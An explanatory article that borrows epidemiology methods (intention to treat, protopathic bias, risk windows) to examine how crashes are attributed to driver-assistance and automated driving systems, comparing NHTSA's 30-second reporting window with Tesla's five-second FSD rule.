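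Psaty and Kronmal prefer intention to treat for this reason, and want researchers to report it even when they planned an on-treatment analysis. They accept that on-treatment analysis may detect harm better if the harm occurs only during use. Intention to treat can also mislead when people switch treatments. If patients can't tolerate a useless drug and change to one that works, the analysis counts their recovery as a benefit of the useless drug.

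### Why people stop

Stopping a drug is informative when the people who stop have a different risk from those who continue. A patient on a painkiller may notice swollen ankles or shortness of breath, stop taking it, and have a heart attack three weeks later. A rule that counts only events within 14 days of the last dose would exclude that heart attack, even if the drug caused both the symptoms and the heart attack.

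The effect of excluding late events from the drug group depends on the type of study. Suppose a drug group and a comparison group each have 20 events in 1,000 person-years, and 5 of the drug group's events occur more than 14 days after people stop taking the drug. A trial with a 14-day limit leaves out those 5 events, so the rate ratio is about 15/20, or 0.75. A database study that compares time on the drug with time off it counts the same 5 events in the comparison group, so the ratio is about 15/25, or 0.6. The second error is larger because moving the events both lowers the drug group's rate and raises the comparison group's rate.

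Protopathic bias also begins with early symptoms, but here the disease is already present before the treatment changes. For example, someone with an undiagnosed stomach cancer has stomach pain, and a doctor prescribes a drug that reduces acid. When the cancer is found six months later, the records show the drug was taken before the diagnosis, so the drug looks like a cause.

Suppose 40 of 100 cancer patients started an acid-reducing drug in the six months before diagnosis because of such pain, while 10 of 100 people without cancer took it. The odds ratio is (40 × 90) ÷ (60 × 10), or 6, even if the drug does not cause cancer.

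Protopathic bias can also make a drug look safe. Someone may stop taking a drug because of early symptoms of a disease it did not cause, and the diagnosis then comes after they have stopped. Their records may look the same as those of a patient whom the drug harmed. The two cases differ in whether the drug could have caused the illness, which depends on when the illness began.

The two problems need opposite corrections. For protopathic bias, researchers often ignore drug use that began shortly before the diagnosis, since the disease had probably started by then. For harm that appears after stopping, they need to extend the period in which an event still counts against the drug. Using the wrong correction makes matters worse. Ignoring recent use would discard a heart attack that a drug caused within weeks, and extending the window would count a cancer against the drug even if the cancer was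 there before the first tablet.

Researchers align the start of follow-up to prevent immortal time, but this solves neither problem. *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2022) lists immortal time among the biases of study design, but protopathic bias among those of the study population. Someone has to find out why the treatment changed, usually by reading the patient's notes.

### Too short or too long

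A risk window is the period after an exposure starts or ends in which researchers count events as possibly caused by it. Like an attribution window, a risk window that is too short misses harm, and one that is too long dilutes the effect with events that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a large group of people stop taking a drug, and a comparison group of the same size never took it. The comparison group has one event a day. The former users have three a day for the first 14 days and one a day after that. The drug therefore causes 28 extra events, all within two weeks of stopping.

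| Window after stopping | Events, former users / comparison | Ratio | Extra events | Extra events ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21 / 7 | 3.00 | 14 | 2.6 |
| 14 days | 42 / 14 | 3.00 | 28 | 3.7 |
| 90 days | 118 / 90 | 1.31 | 28 | 1.9 |
| 365 days | 393 / 365 | 1.08 | 28 | 1.0 |

The seven-day window gives the right ratio but misses half the harm. The longer windows include all of it, but the ratio shrinks towards 1. If r is the true ratio, L₀ the true length of the risk period and L a longer window, the ratio becomes:

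diluted ratio = 1 + (r − 1) × L₀/L

The last column compares the extra events with the random variation expected in the difference between the two counts. A value above about 2 is conventionally significant. The year-long window includes every event the drug caused, yet a researcher using it would probably report no significant effect.

Something like this may have happened in VICTOR, a British trial that gave rofecoxib or a placebo to people who had had surgery for bowel cancer. Half of the rofecoxib patients took the drug for less than about seven months, because Merck's withdrawal of it ended the trial early. Patient Care's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late* (2007) reports that 15 patients on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo had a clotting event during treatment or the next 14 days, for a relative risk of 2.66 (1.03 to 6.86). With two more years of follow-up, the totals rose to 21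 and 14, and the relative risk fell to 1.50 (0.76 to 2.94). The later period had 6 events in the rofecoxib group and 8 in the placebo group, so including it diluted the earlier difference.

In APPROVe, the ratio also fell when the window grew, but for a different reason. The later events were still more common with rofecoxib, but the relative difference was smaller than for the earlier ones. For the combined outcome, the original analysis had 34 cases with rofecoxib and 18 with placebo, a relative risk of 2.06. The longer follow-up had 59 and 34, a hazard ratio of 1.79, so the number of extra cases rose from 16 to 25. Someone who saw only the ratios might think the two trials showed the same thing. The harm may last longer after three years of use than after seven months, but neither trial had enough late events to establish that.

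### Letting the data choose the window

Vaccine researchers face the same choice, because a vaccine may cause a reaction within days or only after several weeks. They often use self-controlled designs, which compare each person with themselves at another time. In a self-controlled case series, everyone has had the event, and researchers test whether events cluster after vaccination.

Suppose 60 people had a seizure during a year in which they all received a vaccine. If 10 of the seizures came in the 28 days after vaccination and 50 in the other 337 days, the rate ratio is (10/28) ÷ (50/337), or 2.4. The method compares each person only with themselves, so differences between people that stay constant over the year, such as sex or a long-standing illness, can't explain the result. Season and age can still affect the result, so researchers adjust for them.

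Researchers have usually chosen the window in advance, based on what they know of the biology. Xu and colleagues (2011) proposed using the study's data to find it, by calculating the rate ratio for many window lengths and examining how it changes. If the rate triples for exactly 14 days in a year, the ratio is highest, at 3, when the window is also 14 days. A 7-day window gives 2.89, because the second week of raised risk falls in the comparison period and increases its rate. A 28-day window gives 2 and a 56-day window gives 1.5.

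With few events, the highest ratio may be due to chance, so Xu and colleagues also look at how the ratio declines. Once the window is longer than the true risk period, the ratio falls in a straight line when plotted against one divided by the average time at risk, as the dilution formula implies. The point where the line begins helps to identify the right window length.

The method is useful for estimating how long a risk lasts, but it shouldn't be used to produce a headline figure. Trying twenty windows and reporting the largest ratio tends to exaggerate the effect, and may show one where none exists. It is safer to choose the window with one set of data and measure the effect with another.

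Researchers who use self-controlled case series also assume that an event doesn't affect whether or when the exposure occurs. A child who has just had a seizure may get a vaccine later than planned, so few seizures appear in the days just before vaccination. Researchers can leave those days out of the comparison. The assumption fails much more seriously for hand-overs, because an approaching crash often prompts the driver to take over.

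### Stopping a drug and handing over control

Patients often stop taking a drug, and drivers often take over from a driving system, because something is already going wrong. The effects can also outlast use. If the system has steered the car into the wrong lane, the car is still there after the driver takes the wheel, just as a damaged artery remains damaged after the last tablet.

The time scales are very different, however. A drug can cause damage that leads to a heart attack months later, while a driver who has had control for ten minutes on a clear road has usually recovered from whatever position the system left the car in. A driver may also hand over and resume control many times on one trip, whereas patients in the rofecoxib trials typically stopped taking the drug once.

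A hand-over also brings in a driver, who may prevent a crash that the system was about to cause or cause one that it would have avoided. Nobody takes over a painkiller's job when a patient stops taking it, so there is less doubt about whose actions contributed to a late heart attack. A driving system, unlike a tablet, can also start the hand-over itself. If a company counts only crashes in which its system was active at impact, software that gives up control earlier will have a better record, even if people crash just as often.

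Another advantage of drug trials is that they assign treatment at random. Intention-to-treat analysis works because the two groups were alike at the start, and it needs no 14-day cutoff. Comparing all crashes in cars with a system against all crashes in cars without it also needs no window, but buyers choose their own cars, so the groups may differ from the start.

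## US crash reports: state at impact and the 30-second rule

After a crash, it is often easiest to find out whether the system was on at the moment of impact. A count that uses only this fact has a zero-second window. It leaves out every crash in which control passed to the driver after the danger began, no matter how little time the driver had left.

### Sixteen Teslas at emergency scenes

Between January 2018 and January 2022, 16 Teslas driving on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles on US highways. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), Autopilot stopped controlling the car on average less than one second before the first impact. Most of the cars gave a collision warning just before impact, and automatic emergency braking came on in about half of the crashes.

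In the crashes where NHTSA had video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels about 230 metres. Autopilot was in control for most of that distance, but a count by state at impact could still record the crash as manual driving because Autopilot was off for the last few car lengths.

For these 16 crashes, NHTSA gives only the average gap between Autopilot stopping and the impact, which was less than one second. The gaps therefore total less than 16 seconds, so at most three of them can have lasted five seconds or more. A five-second window includes at least 13 of the crashes, and a 30-second window includes all 16. A zero-second window includes only the crashes in which Autopilot was still on at impact, and we can't tell from the average how many there were.

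A driver who brakes at the last moment could produce the short gap between Autopilot switching off and the crash, since braking commonly switches driver assistance off. NHTSA does not explain the timing. Tesla's published count includes crashes in which Autopilot switched off within five seconds before impact, so switching off just before a crash would not keep it out of that count. The short gap therefore isn't evidence that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off before a crash to protect its record.

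In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had data on the driver's actions, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no reminder to pay attention until the final minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. NHTSA thought the drivers may have been complying with the monitoring system. It added that misuse by a driver does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the design.

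In a later report on the same investigation, NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in only 8. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Most of these drivers braked too late to avoid the crash, if they braked at all, so knowing who had control at impact tells us little about how the crash came about.

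### Test cars in California

Companies that test automated vehicles on California's public roads must report their crashes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, with a written account of each. Alambeigi, McDonald and Tankasala (2020), in *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles*, reviewed the 167 reports from October 2014 to June 2019. They used a field in the database to identify 96 crashes in automated mode, then read the accounts and found another 18 that happened while control was passing to the test driver. The test driver was driving in the remaining 53.

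Counting only the 96 would have missed 18 (16%) of the 114 crashes that involved automation. Adding those 18 to the 53 manual crashes would not have helped much. They would have made up a quarter of that group but had little in common with the rest, because nearly all the manual crashes happened while the test car was standing still.

One of the 18 crashes happened on 14 September 2016. A test car was completing a lane change by itself when another car cut in front of it from the far lane. The test driver took control and quickly merged back into the original lane, where a vehicle approaching from behind hit the test car's rear corner. State at impact makes this a human driver's crash, but the driver was escaping a conflict that the other car's sudden lane change had caused while the test car was driving itself. With a longer window, engineers would see the crash and have to work out whether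 the software could have avoided the conflict.

Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, broke the written accounts of 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 into ordered events. In each crash, the car had been driving itself before the collision or disengagement. A disengagement appeared in 24% of the sequences, and the probability that the collision was the next event was 68%. Multiplying the two gives about 16% of all the crashes, the same share that Alambeigi and colleagues found with their narrower category. A rule that accepts only crashes directly after a disengagement would therefore miss about a third of the crashes that involved one.

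Few disengagements lead to a crash, but the risk is still high for such a brief event. Song and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the California reports in which 1 in 178 disengagements led to a crash. In the years that Song and colleagues studied, the two companies that tested most, Waymo and Cruise, had 15 and 67 crashes per million miles. At those rates, one disengagement carried about as much crash risk as 370 miles of Waymo's testing or 80 miles of Cruise's.

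Much of that risk may have existed before the hand-over, as in the invented fleet. According to Alambeigi and colleagues, earlier studies of the California data had found no crashes during hand-overs that the system started. The Tesla crashes show that a count based on state at impact can miss cases where the software gives up control, but in California, crashes mostly dropped out of the automated count because people took over.

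### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting uses a 30-second window to include crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on shortly before impact but off at impact. NHTSA first issued the order in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to about a hundred named companies. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, provided the crash was serious enough.

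A system also counts as engaged if someone tried to switch it on during that period, even if the attempt was rejected or aborted. Suppose a driver presses the button on a bend, the system refuses, and the driver lets go of the wheel, thinking the car is steering itself, and crashes. The software never had control, so a rule based only on when the system was driving would leave the crash out, however long its window. Under NHTSA's definition, the company has to report it, and investigators can then ask whether the car made the refusal clear.

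Besides Level 2 systems, the order covers what NHTSA calls automated driving systems. These include driverless systems, prototypes that companies test with a safety driver aboard, and Level 3 systems, which do all the driving in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. The thresholds depend on the type of system.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
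| Death, someone taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 calendar days | Report within 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within 5 calendar days |
| Lesser property damage | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the car was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object |

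The original rules required companies to report Level 2 crashes that led to a tow-away, according to a letter from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), the carmakers' trade association. Since June 2025, a tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. A fall in Level 2 reports after that date may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than safer driving.

The five-day deadline starts when a company receives notice of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include news stories, lawsuits and customer complaints that nobody has verified. But a company doesn't have to report a crash it never hears about. Consumer Reports (2026) gives two examples involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of one in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it a month later.

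Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that programme to transmit crash information. A company whose cars send crash data automatically will learn of more crashes and file more reports, so its system may look worse simply because the company knows more. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to look for crashes if they have the technical means.

The Alliance pointed out in 2021 that many cars' event data recorders do not store the full 30 seconds before a crash. If a driver switched the system off 20 seconds before impact and the recorder kept only the last few seconds, the company would need another source, such as the driver's account, to know that the order covers the crash.

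### Crash reports without miles

NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. It asked for another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, and kept the order as it was after considering 14 comments on an earlier notice. It expects 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,425 for automated driving systems. These totals don't show which kind of system is safer, because companies have to report minor scrapes for automated driving systems but not for Level 2, and they still don't have to report mileage.

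NHTSA agrees that people should not use the reports in this way. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it did not design the programme for normalised comparisons, which account for how much each system drives. In its view, adding total mileage would change the order's focus and create more work for companies. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular system.

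The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, wants companies to report mileage monthly for each location. In a letter to NHTSA (IIHS, 2026), it describes trying to use crash reports to compare Level 4 vehicles, which need no driver ready to take over, with human drivers. It discarded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or no crash occurred. It then discarded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than those people usually report to the police.

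The institute's selection kept about 17 of every 100 records. Dividing the full number of records by the miles driven, and comparing the result with the rate of police-reported crashes by human drivers, would make the vehicles look about six times worse than the institute's selection does. Changing the attribution window would not correct this, because most of the excess comes from counting minor events for the vehicles but not for human drivers.

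The institute also asked NHTSA to record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact. A report filed under the 30-second rule doesn't by itself show who was driving at impact. With that field, researchers could count the same crashes by state at impact and by the 30-second rule and see how much the result changes. Recording the number of seconds between the system stopping and the crash would be even more useful, because researchers could then apply any window up to 30 seconds.

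Some of the data also list the wrong type of system. NHTSA warns on its web page about the order that companies had sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse. NHTSA also used to sort crashes in its charts by whether the vehicle had an automated driving system on board, and now sorts them by the type of system that was on before the crash. The old method could misclassify a crash if the vehicle had both types and was using the Level 2 one.

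NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has said it will reconsider the length of the window in the process. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a separate planned rule on assessing the performance of automated driving systems, including metrics for tracking safety outcomes. That rule might be a better place for crash rates per mile, but as described it would not cover Level 2 systems.

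### The carmakers' request for five seconds

In 2021, the carmakers asked NHTSA whether it wanted them to extend their recorders to 30 seconds. They objected to the order's scope, workload and deadlines, but did not ask for a shorter window. They contested its length five years later, when the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked NHTSA to require reports only if the system was engaged within five seconds of the crash.

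Their reason was consistency with European practice. The Alliance quotes UN Regulation 171, which requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approved its system of any safety-critical occurrence in which the system was on, or "had been switched to 'on' mode within the last 5 seconds". The Alliance takes this to mean any use of the system in those five seconds. Read literally, however, the clause refers to when someone switched the system on, so it's unclear whether it covers a system that had been on for an hour and went off three seconds before a crash.

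Copying the five-second window would not make American and European counts comparable, because the UN rule applies to safety-critical occurrences, while NHTSA's order uses a fixed list of injuries and damage. The Alliance also offered no evidence that the risk from a hand-over ends within five seconds, and that evidence would be needed to justify a shorter window if the aim is to find defects.

The Alliance's larger complaint was that carmakers have to check every crash they hear of to see whether they must report it. The Alliance estimated that carmakers had submitted about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year to NHTSA under a different rule between 2018 and 2022. A five-second window would save little of this work, because someone would still have to check each crash to find out when the system was last on. The Alliance's other proposal, to end Level 2 reporting altogether, would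 save far more, but it would also remove from the federal count every crash that follows a hand-over in an ordinary Level 2 car.

NHTSA kept the 30 seconds to allow for the time needed to pass control between the system and the driver, and for possible confusion about which of them is driving. It added that a different length might make it hard to compare new reports with old ones. This argument is weak for Level 2 systems, because dropping tow-aways in 2025 had already made their reports harder to compare. Researchers can test the argument about passing control, and NHTSA invited them to send data.

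### How long the danger lasts after a driver takes over

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each recording runs from 10 seconds before the system switches off to 10 seconds after. They reviewed the recordings by hand and kept 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle, excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

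The main measure is time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

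The margin can keep shrinking even while the driver brakes. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead, then:

rate of change of time to collision = −1 + (s × b)/c²

Time to collision starts to rise only once b exceeds c²/s. In the example above, that is 10²/30, or about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is fairly firm braking. At 2 metres per second squared, time to collision still falls by 0.4 seconds every second. Braking also takes time to build up. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

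Wang and Zhou's figures show that the most dangerous moment often comes just after the system has switched off, when a count by state at impact already treats the driving as manual. The 78.5% does not show that taking over made things worse, because they selected those cases for a gap that was still closing. If neither vehicle had changed speed, time to collision would have kept falling in every one. Among all 3,827 takeovers with usable measurements before and after, the share was 62.5%.

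The order of events at the hand-over makes that count even less reliable. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it depended partly on how each system detects a takeover. If two cars crashed in the same way and their drivers reacted at the same moment, a zero-second window might still count one crash as automated and the other as manual because one system took slightly longer to switch off.

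Wang and Zhou also measured how long the conflict lasted. They counted it as over once time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, for at least one second. In the 2,031 closing cases, the median was 2.1 seconds, and an estimated 75.5% were over within five seconds. The estimate assumes that cases the researchers could no longer follow would have ended like the rest. The same kind of assumption caused problems in the rofecoxib trial.

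If about a quarter of these conflicts last longer than five seconds, a five-second window will probably miss some of the crashes they cause, but we can't tell how many. Most takeovers do not end in a crash, and the longest conflicts may not be the ones most likely to cause one. The drivers may also be unusual, since the recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driving system, and many were provided by volunteers.

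There is less evidence for the remaining 25 seconds of NHTSA's window. Wang and Zhou's recordings stop 10 seconds after the hand-over, so they cannot show whether risk is still higher after 20 seconds. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. That range fits within 30 seconds, but it doesn't show how long people drive badly after taking control.

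Whether that difference matters depends on what the system does in the meantime. If it keeps driving until the person is ready, a slow takeover doesn't lengthen the time a window has to cover after the system stops. If it asks for help and switches off at once, the car may have no effective driver for many seconds, and a five-second window could run out before the person has taken control. Trained test drivers are a poor guide to how long this might take. They took over an average of about 0.85 seconds after an alert in the California reports, according to studies that Song and colleagues cite.

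The longer window also catches more unrelated crashes. Suppose drivers take over from the system once for every 20 minutes of manual driving, and 1,000 ordinary crashes are spread evenly over that driving. About 25 of them would happen within 30 seconds of a takeover, compared with about 4 within five seconds. The real number is probably higher, since people often switch a system off as they leave a motorway or approach a junction, where crashes are more common.

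If crash researchers knew exactly how long after a hand-over each crash happened, they could use the data to choose a window, as vaccine researchers do, by finding the point where the crash rate levels off. NHTSA's reports could show that point if it comes well before 30 seconds. Otherwise, the reports can't show how much longer the window should be, because companies don't have to report crashes that happen more than 30 seconds after a hand-over.

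## Tesla's five-second rule

Tesla already uses the five-second window that carmakers want for federal crash reports. Its FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as highways and can change lanes by itself. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, counts a collision as an FSD collision if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The company says this allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control.

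Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that five seconds is too short. He points out that the federal rule reaches back 30 seconds and that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. He calls the shorter window an intentional choice that removes some crashes from FSD's count.

Two US senators raised the objection in a letter to NHTSA, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June. They asked whether the agency had evaluated the five-second window, and argued that dangerous driving by the system can force a driver to disengage "moments before a collision". But a five-second window covers most such cases. The dispute is over crashes that happen between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD stops.

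Koopman is right about the direction of the error, since a longer window can only add crashes to FSD's count. He doesn't estimate how many it would add, and Tesla doesn't publish the number. But we can use Tesla's figures to work out how many crashes the window would have to exclude for FSD to be no safer than manual driving.

### How many crashes would have to move

The dashboard covers North America from January to October 2025. A collision counts as major if it deployed an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner. The FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer. The manual figures below are for Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

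On highways, there were 142 major collisions with FSD in 1,205.98 million miles, and 2,430 with manual driving in 11,409.10 million. The rate ratio is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.66.

Now suppose some of the 2,430 manual crashes really belong to FSD because they happened soon after a hand-over. If a and A are FSD's crashes and miles, and b and B are the manual ones, then the two rates become equal when x crashes have moved:

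(a + x)/A = (b − x)/B, so x = (bA − aB)/(A + B)

For highways, x is about 104, or 4.3% of the manual crashes. On local roads, FSD had 49 crashes in 82.11 million miles and manual driving had 2,810 in 2,811.67 million, so x is about 32, or 1.1%. The table also includes the two kinds of road in between, arterials (main through roads) and urban collectors (the busier streets within a town).

| Road | FSD crashes / million miles | Manual crashes / million miles | Rate ratio | Crashes to move | Share of manual crashes |
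|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 / 1,205.98 | 2,430 / 11,409.10 | 0.55 | 104 | 4.3% |
| Arterial | 29 / 201.38 | 1,153 / 2,510.83 | 0.31 | 59 | 5.1% |
| Urban collector | 162 / 422.59 | 6,275 / 8,258.19 | 0.50 | 151 | 2.4% |
| Local | 49 / 82.11 | 2,810 / 2,811.67 | 0.60 | 32 | 1.1% |

These percentages make the result look fragile, as if a clerical error of one crash in a hundred could erase FSD's advantage on local roads. But they are small mainly because people drove so many more miles manually. If r is the rate ratio, the share of manual crashes that must move is:

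x/b = (1 − r) × A/(A + B)

FSD drove less than 3% of the local miles in the table, so the share would be below 3% even if FSD had never crashed on a local road.

Comparing the missing crashes with FSD's own count is more informative. On highways, the count would have to rise from 142 to 246, so about 42% of all the crashes that belong to FSD would have to happen more than five seconds after it stopped. The figure is about 40% for local roads and 67% for arterials.

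### How many crashes come after five seconds

There is little direct evidence on this, but one set of crashes gives a rough idea. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes between 2018 and 2022 involving Autopilot, Tesla's older system. The drivers turned the wheel hard enough to override the automatic steering, apparently without meaning to switch it off, while cruise control kept the car moving. The car then drifted out of its lane and usually ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA does not give times for the other 12.

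If all 12 came later, and Tesla's rule counts the same share, 43 in 55, of all the crashes that belong to FSD, the highway count would rise from 142 to about 182. Moving those 40 crashes out of the manual column would leave 2,390 there, and the ratio would become (182/1,205.98) ÷ (2,390/11,409.10), or about 0.72. On local roads, the same assumptions would move about 14 crashes and raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.77.

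This is an illustration rather than an estimate, and it could be wrong in either direction. It probably moves too many crashes in one respect. All 55 of NHTSA's crashes followed an override, but FSD was still driving at impact in some of Tesla's 142, and a high number of those crashes does not imply more crashes long after FSD went off. Some of the 12 untimed crashes may also have happened within five seconds.

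On the other hand, a car that nobody is steering leaves its lane quickly, while drivers who know they have taken over may struggle for longer before they crash. NHTSA also started from crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use during or leading up to the crash. If a driver had switched Autopilot off 20 seconds earlier, perhaps nobody mentioned it and the crash never reached the investigators.

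Federal reports on automated test vehicles offer a second rough check. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted crashes in which the automated system had been on in the preceding 30 seconds. About 400 of these crashes involved cars or other light vehicles with a safety driver aboard. Based on the rounded yearly percentages, the driver had deliberately switched the system off before impact in about 22% of them. The system was also off in another 10% or so, but the reason isn't clear from the category.

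If all of those crashes had happened more than five seconds after the system went off, a five-second rule would have counted only about two-thirds of the total. Scaling up FSD's highway count to match would give about 211 crashes and a ratio of 0.84. This assumption is deliberately extreme, since many hand-overs come just before impact, yet the count is still well short of 246. The comparison is loose because the safety drivers were trained and the reports include minor scrapes that would never set off an airbag.

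As in the invented fleet, correcting the mileage makes little difference. If drivers using FSD on highways take over once every 20 miles, adding another 25 seconds of driving at 60 mph after each takeover would increase FSD's highway mileage by about 2% and lower the illustrative ratio from 0.72 to 0.70.

Many of the 2,430 manual crashes would still count as manual under any window, because they happened in cars whose drivers never used FSD. If a fifth of the 2,430, or 486, happened in cars that sometimes used FSD, 104 of those 486 (21%) would have to count as FSD crashes for the rates to be equal. All 104 would also have to follow a hand-over closely enough for FSD to have played a part.

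The five-second rule could therefore explain a substantial part of FSD's apparent advantage. In the illustration, it explains more than a third of the gap between 0.55 and 1. The rule is unlikely to explain the whole advantage unless late crashes are about twice as common as the 12 untimed cases suggest. Tesla could largely settle how much it explains by publishing the number of crashes that happened 5 to 30 seconds after FSD stopped.

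Outsiders can't easily count these crashes. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports under the federal order, including one on a fatal crash at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, according to Electrek. Tesla had told regulators that the system was "verified engaged", but no police statement or news report had mentioned it. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on further deaths in records that are still redacted. According to the senators' letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of such crashes, claiming they are confidential business information.

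### Easier miles

The window affects only crashes that follow a hand-over, but a driver's choice of when to use FSD affects every mile in the comparison. Highways made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles. They are much safer per mile than other roads, so FSD would have a lower overall crash rate even if it made no difference on any given road.

Pooling Tesla's counts across all four kinds of road makes FSD's crash rate look lower relative to manual driving than it would if both drove the same mix of roads. The pooled counts are 382 crashes in 1,912 million FSD miles and 12,668 in 24,990 million manual miles, so FSD's crash rate is 0.39 times the manual rate. If FSD kept its own crash rate on each kind of road but drove the manual fleet's mix of roads, the ratio would be 0.52. Tesla avoids most of this error on the dashboard by reporting each kind of road separately.

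The error was larger for Autopilot, which people used almost entirely on fast roads. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined Tesla's quarterly safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower than that of Teslas driven manually with active safety features. But in an earlier driving study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles.

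Goodall treated those roads as freeways. In a national study of drivers in their own cars, the crash rate was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways, and he assumed that this also held for Teslas. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway rate, then:

23.9 = f × (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01), so f is about 22.3

Adjusted to the national mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads, Autopilot's rate becomes 22.3 × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01), or about 38.6. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because that driving was already close to the national mix. The ratio of the two rates for the quarter rises from 0.49 to 0.78. Across all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduces Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot has the higher adjusted rate.

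That correction does not apply to the FSD figures, because the 0.55 already compares highways with highways. Tesla defines highways as limited-access roads, which partly answers Koopman's complaint that Tesla's public report left the definition unclear. Highway miles still differ from one another, however. Tesla says it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation across its fleet, and that these may influence when drivers use FSD. It describes the results as "observational associations", not causal estimates.

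In a Reuters investigation summarised by TechSpot, researchers said that drivers often disengage FSD in more challenging situations. Koopman cites reports that FSD also turns itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. Goodall notes that Autopilot users often switched it off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, where crashes are more likely. FSD can do both itself, so this should bias FSD's crash figures less.

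Suppose hard highway miles, such as those in heavy rain or dense traffic, are five times as dangerous as easy ones, whoever is driving. If they make up 30% of manual miles but 5% of FSD miles, a system that makes no difference to safety would have a ratio of (0.95 + 0.05 × 5) ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 5), or 0.55. Selection this strong would produce Tesla's highway result without any contribution from the window.

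If both errors are present, each can be smaller and together they could still explain the whole advantage. If late crashes raise the ratio to 0.72, hard miles need to be only about three times as dangerous to explain the rest. The 5% and 30% are invented, and nobody outside Tesla knows the real proportions. But the example shows why a window might help erase the advantage even when it cannot do so alone.

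Tesla's European figures suggest that driving conditions can matter this much. Manual Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles in Europe, compared with 0.213 in North America. That ratio is also 0.55, though neither group was using FSD. Roads, speeds, drivers and cars all differ between the continents, so the comparison doesn't show which miles North American drivers choose to drive with FSD, but it does show that a ratio of 0.55 can arise without any difference in automation.

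### Different drivers

FSD users may also differ from other Tesla drivers. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be more mature drivers or live in wealthier areas with better roads. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) similarly suggests that users of early versions of supervised systems may be unusually attentive.

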